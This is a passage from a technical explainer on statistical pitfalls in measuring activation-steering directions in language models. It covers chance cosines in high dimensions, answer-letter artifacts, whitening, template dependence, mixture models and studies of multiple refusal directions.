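Neither study measured difference vectors, so the figures are only a guide to what to expect from such vectors. The table shows what values like these would mean for 250 unrelated difference vectors that are equally likely to point either way along any line.

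| Effective dimension | Typical size of a chance cosine | Average pairwise cosine needed to reject at 5 percent (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.00015 |
| 940 | 0.033 | 0.0003 |
| 98 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.003 |

With an effective dimension of 940, a Rayleigh test that assumed an even spread would reject about 22 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Sign randomization avoids this problem.

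Unequal variance alone can't explain strong agreement. It makes individual cosines larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative, but their average is still zero. With 250 unrelated vectors, $\bar R$ would typically be around 0.06 whatever the effective dimension, so a value of 0.5 needs another explanation.

The distortion matters more when a researcher compares just two vectors, such as the steering vectors for two behaviors. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero if directions are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, about three if the effective dimension is 940, and only one if it is 98. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* compared directions computed from text with directions for the same concepts computed from images. For five of eight concepts in UniAR, the cosines were between 0.14 and 0.60. The baseline for random directions was ±0.03, which is roughly the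 range for an even spread over 4,000 dimensions. The larger cosines would still exceed a much wider baseline, but 0.14 might not.

Computing the effective dimension from the eigenvalues of a sample of 250 difference vectors would give about 236 even if the vectors were evenly spread, because they span at most 250 of the 4,096 dimensions. Averaging the squared cosines between *different* vectors and taking the reciprocal works better. A real shared direction also lowers the estimate. In the noise example, the estimate would be about 123, although the noise itself is evenly spread. Subtracting one difference vector from another removes whatever all pairs share, so a researcher could compute the effective dimension from 125 such double differences instead.

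### A direction that comes from the format

In the noise example, all the statistics would be identical if $v$ were the effect of the answer letter, the wording of a template or a line break that appears in every positive example.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by changing the answer letters after computing the steering vector. Their main dataset describes the same behavior in the same setting, but varies the circumstances so that the behavior is taboo, normal or expected. When computing the vectors, they always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They recorded the activation after the model had read the options, just before the answer letter.

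They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector for "expected" should now favor whichever letter means "expected", while a vector for the letter C should still favor C. The table shows averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is the change in the log-probability of one answer relative to another, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

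| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, and the vector appeared to work very well. Under every other letter assignment, its effect matched the letter more than the meaning, and under two of them it moved the model away from the intended meaning.

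Gao and colleagues traced the effect to the answer format. When they computed the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98.3 percent. They also isolated a small subspace to which the model's choice of letter was especially sensitive. The part of the steering vector inside this subspace had only 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3 percent of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1 percent. Removing the part inside the subspace did not make the vector's effect follow the meaning of the options any better.

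Any test based on angles can mislead, because cosines weight components by their length, not by their effect on the output. The part of the steering vector that produced almost all of the effect has a cosine of only 0.39 with the full vector, while the part that had almost no effect has a cosine of 0.92. A set of difference vectors could therefore have high cosine similarity because of components that hardly affect the answer.

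The result has exceptions. On a dataset of moral judgments about actions, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. On the main dataset, the same was true for one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, when Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and the symbols used for them. So a researcher has to test which explanation applies.

Other features of the prompts can cause the same problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) planted an irrelevant topic direction in its data. When the topics were skewed, one method's steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted direction. The study's own method, which accounts for variation within each class, reduced the cosine to 0.071.

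For answer letters, there is a simple check that uses only the difference vectors. Compute one mean from the pairs in which the myopic answer is A and another from those in which it is B. If the behavior contributes a vector $b$ to every pair and the letter contributes $+l$ or $-l$, at right angles to $b$, the cosine between the two means is

$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert l\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2 + \lVert l\rVert^2}$$

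A value near 1 means the behavior dominates, and a value near −1 means the letter does. In the toy example, where they contribute equally, the value is 0. The same comparison works for templates, but it can only reveal artifacts that vary within the dataset. If every positive answer begins with "No", there are no positive answers with a different opening to compare them with.

### Every angle depends on an inner product

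All the cosines so far use the ordinary inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Other reasonable inner products can give very different cosines.

Centering, the mildest change, subtracts the average activation from each activation. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after we subtract an average of (10, 0). This doesn't change the difference vectors. Centering the difference vectors would be a mistake, though, because it subtracts the steering vector and removes the agreement that the tests measure.

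Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. If their covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, it replaces each vector $d$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}d$. Suppose activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so that whitening divides the first coordinate by 10:

| Two difference vectors | Cosine before whitening | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|
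| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | 0 |
| (10, 1) and (−1, 10) | 0 | 0.70 |

If half of the difference vectors were (10, 1) and the other half (10, −1), whitening would lower $\bar R$ from 0.995 to 0.71 and make what looked like one direction look like two at right angles.

Whitening is meant to keep a few high-variance directions from determining every comparison. For this reason, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, whitened image and text embeddings before modeling them with von Mises-Fisher distributions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitened cosines to compare a direction for correct reasoning with one for refusing harmful requests. In two Qwen models, the cosine was negative throughout the middle and later layers, with an average size of about 0.13.

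But the variance that whitening removes may be meaningful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the positions of words along directions in a model's embeddings with people's ratings of the same words. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and whitening lowered them. The paper's explanation is that people's judgments of different qualities are themselves correlated, so making the directions uncorrelated discards information.

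Whitening also needs much more data than a typical set of contrast pairs provides. The covariance matrix of 250 difference vectors in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse, so the usual workaround is to invert it only within the subspace the vectors span. But if we do this with the average of $d_i d_i^\top$, and no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, the cosine between any two different whitened vectors is exactly 0, whatever the data. The covariance should therefore come from a large, separate set of activations.

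A third choice is the causal inner product that Park and colleagues introduced. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, it aims to make concepts that can vary independently perpendicular to each other. It starts from the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. If $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of those vectors over the vocabulary, the inner product of two directions in that space is

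$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

*Concepts Whisper* (2026) points out that its own $\Sigma$ is not strictly a covariance, because it does not subtract the mean.

It would be wrong to apply this formula directly to difference vectors, because they are in activation space. A token's score is the dot product of an activation and an unembedding vector. If we multiply unembedding vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, we must multiply activations by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to keep that score the same. The matching inner product for difference vectors is therefore $d^\top \Sigma\, d'$, which stretches the directions that the other formula shrinks. This inner product, like the proof by Park and colleagues, applies only to the last layer.

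### Which changes count as equivalent?

Yao and colleagues treat this as a problem with the linear representation hypothesis itself. They argue that it is a family of hypotheses that differ on which transformations of the activation space only redescribe the same representation.

| Allowed transformations | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether vectors are parallel, and how many dimensions they span |
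| Similarity: rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus a shift | The above, plus angles, cosines and effective dimension |
| Isometry: rotations and reflections, plus a shift | The above, plus lengths |

Whitening is an affine transformation but usually not a similarity. It keeps exactly parallel difference vectors parallel, but it usually changes the angles between other vectors, so an $\bar R$ of 0.5 would not stay at 0.5. The Rayleigh test, $\kappa$ and every other statistic based on angles belong in the second row of the table.

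Unlike the tests, computing the plain steering vector requires no inner product. If we whiten all the difference vectors, their mean is the whitened steering vector. Scaling each vector to unit length does require an inner product, so if we whiten the vectors before scaling them, their average can point in a different direction from the whitened average of the original unit vectors.

The model's architecture sometimes rules out a way of measuring angles. An attention layer multiplies "query" vectors by "key" vectors, so one can transform the queries and undo the effect in the keys without changing the function the model computes. This changes the angles among the keys, and Yao and colleagues conclude that such angles aren't properties of that function. The transformation leaves the activations between layers unchanged, so it doesn't invalidate cosines measured there, where steering usually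 takes place.

They also consider the objection that training produces one specific set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact regardless of the alternatives. They accept this, but say that a researcher who wants to generalize must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. The objection is strong when the goal is to steer one particular model, because the vector is used only in that model.

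A practical response is to choose the inner product before looking at the results and to report $\bar R$ with and without whitening. If the two values lead to different conclusions, the evidence for a single direction depends on the choice of inner product.

### Related prompts are not independent samples

Shared templates can greatly inflate the average pairwise cosine. Suppose 250 questions come from ten templates, with 25 questions each, and the difference vectors have an average cosine of 0.3 within a template and 0 between templates. No direction is shared across templates, but the average pairwise cosine is still 0.029 because about a tenth of the pairs are within a template. The standardized Rayleigh statistic would be about 326, far above the cutoff of 1.645.

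$\bar R$ would be 0.18, the value that about 30 unrelated vectors would give, so in this sense the 250 questions carry only as much information as 30 unrelated ones. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) makes the same point about radio recordings cut into many segments, where the reliability of the results depends on the number of independent recordings.

The simplest remedy is to average only the cosines between vectors from different templates, which gives 0 here. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher should resample whole templates. Gao and colleagues resampled groups of items that shared a setting and a behavior. Nadaf likewise treated each prompt as one unit, however many answers the model generated for it.

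### Fitting and scoring on the same pairs

Scoring a steering vector on the same pairs used to compute it causes the small-sample bias in $\bar R$ and can distort accuracy far more.

Suppose 250 difference vectors are evenly spread in 4,096 dimensions, with no shared direction. Each has a cosine of about 0.063 with their mean, the steering vector, as before. The standard deviation is only about 0.016, so the cosine is about four standard deviations above zero, and the steering vector would almost certainly rank the positive member above the negative one in all 250 pairs. On new pairs, it would be right half of the time. With an effective dimension of 940, it would still be right on about 97 percent of the original pairs.

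Leave-one-out scoring removes this bias by comparing each vector with the mean of the others:

$$\frac1n\sum_i u_i\cdot m_{-i}, \qquad m_{-i} = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i}u_j}{\big\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}u_j\big\rVert}$$

The leave-one-out score averages 0 for unrelated vectors. When a direction exists, the score is slightly too low because the estimated direction is imperfect. With 20 pairs from the noise example, where the true cosine is 0.30, $\bar R$ would be about 0.37 and the leave-one-out score about 0.24. With 250 pairs, they would be 0.30 and 0.29.

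Leaving out one pair isn't enough if other pairs from its template remain. In the example with ten templates, the leave-one-out score would be about 0.16, although the direction is useless for a new template. Leaving out the whole template gives the correct score of 0.

Researchers have to estimate every quantity the test uses from the training split alone. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists means, standard deviations and principal components among the quantities that researchers often compute from the full dataset by mistake. For difference vectors, the same rule applies to the whitening matrix and the choice of layer. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the one with the highest agreement needs fresh pairs to estimate that layer's true agreement.

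Some steering studies already separate the two steps. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, computed each direction from 256 pairs and evaluated it on other examples. *From Stories to Features* did the same when comparing concepts. It measured the cosine between one concept's vector from the first half of the data and another concept's vector from the second half, so that shared noise couldn't make them look alike. Two steering vectors that consisted entirely of noise would still have a cosine of about 0.5 if they used the same negative examples.

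## Is there one direction with noise around it, or several?

Suppose that half of 250 difference vectors gather around one direction and the other half around a second direction at right angles to it. Within each cluster, $\bar R$ is 0.7. The overall average lies halfway between the two cluster averages, so its length is

$$\bar R = \Big\lVert \tfrac12(0.7\,\mu_1) + \tfrac12(0.7\,\mu_2) \Big\rVert = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.495$$

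A single, looser cluster could have the same $\bar R$, and therefore the same fitted $\kappa$ (about 2,685) and Rayleigh statistic. The steering vector would then point along the behavior's direction, whereas with two clusters it lies 45 degrees from each.

The individual cosines distinguish these cases. If the noise is evenly spread, nearly all of the 31,125 cosines would fall between 0.21 and 0.28 with a single cluster. With two clusters, 15,500 would be near 0.49 and the other 15,625 near 0. Real clusters may be closer together or unequal in size, though, and real noise is uneven, so the cosines are often not enough to tell the cases apart.

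### Tests of the one-cluster model

A von Mises-Fisher distribution is symmetric under rotation about its mean direction. *On optimal tests for rotational symmetry against new classes of hyperspherical distributions* (García-Portugués, Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2017) develops tests of this property for both known and unknown axes. The tests use the leftovers described earlier, obtained by removing each vector's component along the mean direction and rescaling the rest to unit length. One version tests whether the leftovers have a mean direction of their own, and another tests whether they spread more along some axes than others.

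Two clusters leave opposite leftovers, as in the toy example with the answer letters, and only the second version would detect them. The standardized statistic in its Bingham form would be about 54,000 for the two-cluster example. García-Portugués, Paindaveine and Verdebout warn in *test rotasym*, their software documentation, that the tests check only certain consequences of symmetry and can miss other departures from it.

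For steering, false alarms are the bigger problem. If a single cluster had noise with an effective dimension of 940, as in one of the earlier measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the same statistic would be about 420. Almost any set of real difference vectors would probably fail this test, whether or not it contained a second direction.

A goodness-of-fit test checks the whole shape of the distribution. Ebner, Henze and Meintanis (2023), in *A unified approach to goodness-of-fit testing for spherical and hyperspherical data*, fit a distribution to the real vectors $X_1,\dots,X_n$, draw artificial vectors $Y_1,\dots,Y_m$ from the fit, and compare the two sets:

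$$T = \frac{nm}{n+m}\Big[\operatorname{avg} C(X_j - X_k) + \operatorname{avg} C(Y_j - Y_k) - 2\operatorname{avg} C(X_j - Y_k)\Big]$$

One choice for $C$ is $e^{-\gamma\lVert x\rVert^2}$, which shrinks with distance at a rate set by $\gamma$. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are nearly equal and $T$ is small. In our example, the artificial vectors would all be about 1.23 apart, but the real ones would be either 1.01 or 1.41 apart.

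To find the cutoff, they draw a sample from the fitted distribution, refit the model to that sample, draw artificial vectors from the second fit, and compute $T$. Repeating this many times shows how large $T$ gets when the model is correct. Refitting matters because a model always matches the data used to fit it a little too well. The procedure worked well in their simulations, but these all used 50 vectors in three dimensions. Whether the cutoff is valid in large samples when the parameters are estimated is still an open problem.

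An older approach compares the average products $\frac1n\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$ with the values that the fitted von Mises-Fisher distribution implies. Aboussalah (2026), in *The Curved Exponential Family of Cylindrical Distributions*, splits the mismatch into three parts:

- whether the cosines with the mean direction vary as much as they should
- whether those cosines are related to the sideways position
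- whether the sideways scatter is equal in all directions

In 4,096 dimensions, the test checks 8,390,655 restrictions at once and needs more vectors than dimensions, so 250 vectors are far too few. It could work if the vectors were first projected onto 20 directions, which would leave only 209 restrictions to check.

Rejecting a model doesn't show which model is right. When Aboussalah applied the test to ocean wave directions from buoys, it rejected the von Mises-Fisher distribution. A single component with a more flexible shape, which can have one or two peaks, improved the average log-density of new observations by about 0.45.

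*The entropy based goodness of fit tests for generalized von Mises-Fisher distributions* (2020) uses the maximum-entropy property mentioned earlier. If the entropy of the data is well below the maximum possible for their moments, the data did not come from that family. However, entropy would be very difficult to estimate from 250 vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

### A second large eigenvalue

Another approach is to remove the mean direction and look for a direction along which the remaining parts vary unusually widely. Let $r_i = u_i - (u_i\cdot m)\,m$, without rescaling. The largest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_i r_ir_i^\top$ is the greatest variance along any direction. In the two-cluster example, the variance is 0.245 along the line between the clusters and 0.000125 along a typical noise direction.

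When dimensions outnumber vectors, even pure noise produces a large eigenvalue. The standard setting is the spiked covariance model. In the version described in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), each data point is a signal along one line plus noise that is equally strong in every direction. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per direction, the largest eigenvalue from noise alone approaches

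$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\sqrt{p/n}\Big)^2$$

With $p = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $n = 250$ samples, the largest sample eigenvalue from noise alone is about 25 times the true variance $\sigma^2$. A direction with extra variance $\theta$ produces an eigenvalue separate from the noise only if $\theta > \sigma^2\sqrt{p/n}$, or $4.05\,\sigma^2$ here. Statisticians call this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

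According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates around its limit with a Tracy-Widom distribution. In our example, noise would exceed the limit by more than about half a percent only 5 percent of the time. The classical results assume that the dimension $p$ and the sample size $n$ grow in proportion. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (2026) covers the case where $p$ grows as $n^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$. That describes contrast pairs well, since 4,096 is about $250^{1.5}$.

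This method is sensitive enough that two equal clusters with an overall $\bar R$ of 0.5 and evenly spread noise cross the threshold when their centers are only about 6 degrees apart. A researcher who doesn't trust these approximations could use the tests in *Exact distribution-free tests of spherical symmetry applicable to high dimensional data* (2024). Those tests have exact null distributions in every dimension and, given enough dimensions or data, reliably detect certain spiked alternatives.

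### Noise that looks like a second direction

These results all assume equal noise in every direction. Suppose instead that there is one cluster with $\bar R = 0.5$, and that noise in a single outlier coordinate accounts for 10 percent of the vectors' squared length. The variance along that coordinate would be as large as the variance produced by two clusters 65 degrees apart.

Sign randomization can't help here. The products $r_ir_i^\top$ are the same for $r_i$ and $-r_i$, so flipping the leftovers leaves every eigenvalue unchanged.

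The shape of the distribution along the suspect axis is more informative. A researcher can find the axis from half of the contrast pairs and project the other half onto it. Two well-separated clusters would produce two peaks with a gap between them, while elongated noise would usually produce a single peak. The projected pairs have to be separate from those used to find the axis, because in 4,096 dimensions one can almost always find an axis that separates 250 given vectors into two groups.

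Measuring variation along the same axis for unrelated behaviors also helps. If difference vectors for politeness and myopia both vary strongly along it, the axis probably reflects the model's general anisotropy.

Even if the two clusters are real, they might reflect the answer letters or the templates, so the researcher should check whether the clusters correspond to either before concluding that the behavior has two directions.

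### Fitting a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions

A mixture model describes the clusters explicitly. With $K$ components, its density is

$$f(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, C_p(\kappa_k)\, e^{\kappa_k\,\mu_k\cdot u}$$

Each component has its own mean direction $\mu_k$, concentration $\kappa_k$ and weight $\pi_k$, and the weights add up to 1. Nobody knows in advance which vector belongs to which component, so there is no direct formula for the best fit. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm finds one by alternating between assigning the vectors and updating the components:

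1. Choose $K$ and starting values, for example from k-means, a simpler clustering method.
2. For each vector and component, compute the probability that the component produced the vector, called its responsibility:
$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k C_p(\kappa_k) e^{\kappa_k \mu_k\cdot u_i}}{\sum_j \pi_j C_p(\kappa_j) e^{\kappa_j \mu_j\cdot u_i}}$$
3. Let $N_k = \sum_i\gamma_{ik}$. Set the weight $\pi_k$ to $N_k/n$, and point $\mu_k$ along the weighted sum $\sum_i\gamma_{ik}u_i$.
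4. Divide the length of that sum by $N_k$ to get $\bar R_k$, and convert $\bar R_k$ to $\kappa_k$ with the formula for a single cluster.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

Yu and colleagues, who fitted such mixtures to image and text embeddings, use logarithms in step 2 to avoid numerical problems. This is essential in 4,096 dimensions because the odds that a vector belongs to its own cluster rather than the other are about $e^{3900}$ in the two-cluster example.

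With odds like these, nearly every responsibility is 0 or 1, and the algorithm can get stuck immediately. Suppose all 250 vectors come from one cluster with evenly spread noise, and we start by dividing them at random into two groups of 125. Each vector makes up 1/125 of its own group's average, so it lies slightly closer to that average than to the other group's. This effect is $\sqrt{p/n} \approx 4$ times as large as the random variation that could outweigh it. Almost certainly, no vector would switch groups, and the algorithm would stop after one round and return the initial random division as its two clusters.

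This can happen even though mixtures of von Mises-Fisher distributions are identifiable, meaning that different mixtures never have the same density. Identifiability guarantees a unique answer with unlimited data, but EM may not find that answer from 250 vectors. Aboussalah notes that different starting values can lead to different solutions, and keeps the best of ten starts. For difference vectors, one start should divide the vectors by the sign of their projection onto the second eigenvector, since EM may never move away from a random division.

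### Components that are not directions

If every component has its own concentration $\kappa$, the likelihood has no maximum. When a component is centered on a single vector, the density at that vector grows without bound as $\kappa$ increases. The usual remedies are to require a minimum number of vectors per component or to give all components the same $\kappa$.

A mixture whose components have separate concentrations can also split a single direction in two. Suppose all the difference vectors share one direction, but half have a cosine of 0.6 with it and the other half 0.4, because some questions bring out the behavior more clearly than others. A mixture with a tight component and a loose one would fit much better than a single von Mises-Fisher distribution. The two fitted mean directions would be about 13 degrees apart, and that gap would come from estimation error. Researchers should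 therefore report the angles between the components' mean directions as well as the number of components, because that number can exceed the number of directions.

A shared $\kappa$ avoids this particular split, but it gives every cluster the same tightness, even when their true tightness differs. Fitting the model with shared and with separate $\kappa$ shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

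### Choosing the number of components

More components always fit the same vectors at least as well, so the likelihood alone can't determine $K$. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts a penalty of $\frac{q}{2}\log n$ from the log-likelihood, where $q$ is the number of free parameters. A second component adds 4,095 parameters for its mean direction, one for its concentration and one for its weight:

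$$\frac{4097}{2}\log 250 \approx 11{,}311, \qquad \frac{11{,}311}{250} \approx 45 \text{ per vector}$$

Two components have a better BIC than one only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 45 units per vector. The gain is about 800 in the example with clusters at right angles, far above that threshold. Dividing a single cluster at random gains only about 7.5 by fitting noise, so one component still has the better BIC by a clear margin.

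But the penalty is too strict for clusters that are close together. The theory behind it assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the sample grows, and here the second component adds 16 times as many parameters as there are vectors.

The researcher can instead compare held-out likelihoods by fitting each mixture to some of the pairs and computing the log-likelihood of the rest, with pairs that share a template kept in the same group. The penalty for a second component is then the log-likelihood actually lost by estimating another direction, about 9 units per vector in our example.

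The table shows how far apart the centers of two equal clusters must be before each method would typically favor two clusters. It assumes that the noise is evenly spread and that the fitted clusters match the real ones. The last column gives the typical error in the estimated line between the clusters at that distance.

| Method | Overall R̄ of 0.5 | Overall R̄ of 0.2 | Error in the line between clusters |
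|---|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvalue | 6° | 18° | 90° |
| Held-out likelihood | 13° | 36° | 45° |
| BIC | 26° | 67° | 25° |

When $\bar R$ is 0.5, the clusters that BIC misses hardly matter for steering, because the steering vector is within 13 degrees of each center (a cosine of at least 0.97). When agreement is weak, BIC can miss clusters whose centers are 34 degrees from the steering vector, so a BIC that favors one component is not good evidence of a single direction.

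When there are more dimensions than vectors, a second direction can be detected from an eigenvalue close to its threshold, but the estimate of that direction is nearly perpendicular to the real one.

Projecting the vectors onto 20 principal components reduces the penalty for a second component from 45 to 0.23 units per vector, because the second component then adds only 21 parameters. The principal components should be computed from separate data, because otherwise the projection would tend to keep whatever noise is largest in these 250 vectors.

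BIC more readily gives small groups their own component. It would easily add one for ten vectors at right angles to the other 240. It would also add one for just two vectors if their cosine with each other were above about 0.9 and the rest of the data had an $\bar R$ of 0.5. A component may therefore reflect only a single question that appears twice with slightly different wording.

The third way to choose $K$ is to check whether the clusters are stable, by fitting the mixture to many random subsets of the pairs and seeing whether the same vectors keep ending up together. The random division described above would fail this check, because each new start would produce a different division. The subsets should be drawn without replacement, because duplicates are a problem here too. The ordinary bootstrap draws some vectors more than once, and in 4,096 dimensions those exact copies would form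 extremely tight clusters of their own.

All of these methods can mistake elongated noise for several directions. In the example with one outlier coordinate, a two-component mixture would split the single cluster across its long axis, with centers about 54 degrees apart. The log-likelihood would rise by about 180 units per vector, enough to favor the mixture under both BIC and held-out likelihood, and the split would be fairly stable across subsets. A distribution with one center and one long axis would fit even better, with a gain of about 290. So a mixture should be compared with a single cluster that has uneven noise, as well as with a single von Mises-Fisher distribution, before it is taken as evidence of several directions.

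### Five distributions fitted to six models

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, made such a comparison, though not for behaviors. They wanted to know how a model's activations approach their final state as it processes a text. For each of six language models, they took 1,024 passages of 256 tokens and recorded the activation after the last layer, at the last token. They then fitted five kinds of distribution to the directions of these final activations:

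- a uniform distribution over the whole sphere
- a spherical cap, which is uniform within some angle of the mean direction
- a single von Mises-Fisher distribution
- a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions with a shared concentration, which they fitted with k-means instead of EM
- a projected normal, which draws from a normal distribution with unequal variances and scales the result to unit length

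They divided the source documents into training, validation and test sets. They compared artificial samples with real validation data to choose the number of mixture components and the number of unequal axes in the projected normal. Their score averaged the mismatch in four quantities, including the pairwise cosines and the distance to the nearest neighbor, so a perfect match would score 0. On the test data, the best distribution for each model scored between 0.079 and 0.206, 4.6 to 7.5 times better than the uniform sphere.

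Mudarisov and colleagues also tested the fitted distributions on a task not used in the fitting. At each earlier layer, they measured the share of other passages whose final activations were closer in direction to a passage's current activation than its own final activation was. They then replaced the other passages' final activations with draws from each fitted distribution and checked whether the share stayed the same. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 0.3 means the share was off by about a factor of two.

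| Language model | Best match to final activations | Sphere | Cap | One von Mises-Fisher | Mixture | Projected normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Mixture, 64 components (0.206) | 0.537 | 0.379 | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Projected normal (0.151) | 1.278 | 0.365 | 0.429 | 0.195 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-7B | Projected normal (0.192) | 1.910 | 0.266 | 0.348 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
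| Mistral-7B | Projected normal (0.079) | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mixture, 64 components (0.116) | 1.657 | 0.573 | 0.642 | 0.186 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3-8B | Projected normal (0.094) | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.107 |

The projected normal, which has one center and uneven noise, predicted the shares with the lowest error in five of the six models and was practically tied in the sixth. When Mudarisov and colleagues resampled the test documents, its advantage over the mixture was clear in three models and uncertain in the other three. The mixture predicted the shares better than a single von Mises-Fisher distribution in all six models, so comparing only those two could have suggested that the activations form clusters.

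The number of components is another reason to doubt that they are clusters. Several of the mixtures were still improving at 64 components, the largest number tried. About 820 passages were available for the final fit, so 64 components would have only about 13 each.

These results don't carry over directly to steering, because the vectors were whole activations from ordinary web text, recorded after the last layer. Steering studies use differences between paired activations, usually from middle layers. Subtraction removes whatever the two activations share, including much of the variation in topic that might produce clusters in ordinary text. The same five distributions could be fitted to the difference vectors for a behavior such as refusal, and the projected normal would be the most important alternative to the mixture.

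### Rings and curves

A mixture model can also split a continuous shape into clusters. A cyclical concept, such as the time of day, might produce difference vectors arranged in a ring around their mean direction. The model can describe this ring only as a series of clusters, even though the ring has no gaps.

When vectors are spread around a ring, the number of components BIC chooses depends on how many vectors there are. Suppose the shared direction accounts for a quarter of each vector's squared length, the position on the ring for another quarter, and evenly spread noise for the rest. BIC would choose about five components with 250 vectors and about eight with 1,000, because the penalty per vector shrinks as the sample grows. If the clusters were real and the model was right, the number would level off as more vectors were added.

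In other fields, researchers use this flexibility deliberately. Wessel, Murphy-Barltrop and Simpson (2025), in *A comparison of generative deep learning methods for multivariate angular simulation*, needed a general-purpose model for directions in 5 and 10 dimensions. They checked how many components BIC selected for several artificial datasets, then chose 100 for all of them. They wanted enough components to reproduce a wide range of shapes, and did not treat each component as a separate group.

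A plot can often distinguish a ring from clusters. The researcher removes the mean direction, finds the two axes with the most remaining variance, and projects new difference vectors onto them. A ring would appear as a continuous band around an empty center, while clusters would leave gaps along the band. If the fitted components are pieces of a ring, they will also tend to be about equally far from their neighbors.

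Vectors can also lie along an arc, for example if the direction for a behavior changes gradually as requests become more serious. Whether the vectors form an arc or separate clusters matters for steering. Suppose that, apart from noise, the difference vectors are spread evenly along the quarter-circle between two directions at right angles. The steering vector would point at the middle of the arc, within 22.5 degrees of half of them. If the vectors instead formed two equal clusters at the ends, the steering vector would point the same way but be 45 degrees from every vector.

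## Which concepts have been found to need more than one direction?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled whether a chat model refused a request. Two later studies found several such directions for refusal, and other researchers found that no single direction can describe some concepts, such as the days of the week. "More than one direction" means something different in each case, and in some data the extra directions could be little more than noise.

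### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of requests that a model might decline. Some were harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others asked for professional advice, left out necessary information, or required something the model could not do. For each category, they averaged the activations over 32 requests and subtracted the average over 32 ordinary ones. They did not use contrast pairs, so each category has one direction but no difference vectors for individual requests.

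In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model, the 55 cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with an average of 0.55. Joad and colleagues describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, although 26 of the 55 were above 0.6. The categories fell into two groups:

| Comparison | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Among the seven safety and content-policy categories | 0.71 |
| Among the four categories for unclear, unanswerable or unsupported requests | 0.64 |
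| Between the two groups | 0.42 |

Sampling noise can't explain these differences. Directions computed from new samples of 32 requests from the same category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. In the smallest categories, the samples had to overlap, which inflates the cosines, but the crime category, with 190 requests, also reached 0.99. If the categories differed only by noise, directions from different categories would have had cosines just as high.

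The choice of dataset probably explains part of the gap between the groups. All four categories in the second group came from one dataset, CoCoNot. A fifth CoCoNot category, for safety concerns, belongs to the first group, but its average cosine with those four was 0.64, compared with 0.38 for the other six safety categories. The two lowest cosines involve the one category that did not share its ordinary requests with the rest. However, Joad and colleagues found that the requests in every category covered many different topics.

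Averaging all 11 directions after scaling them to unit length gives an $\bar R$ of 0.77, so a typical direction is about 40 degrees from the average. A single refusal vector built this way would match the directions for some categories much more closely than others. Its cosine would be 0.96 with the CoCoNot safety direction but 0.57 with the direction for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous).

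### Do the directions have the same effect?

Joad and colleagues argue that, despite these angles, the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses. When they added each direction to Gemma's activations at high strength, the model refused about 90 percent or more of both harmful and harmless requests, whichever direction they used.

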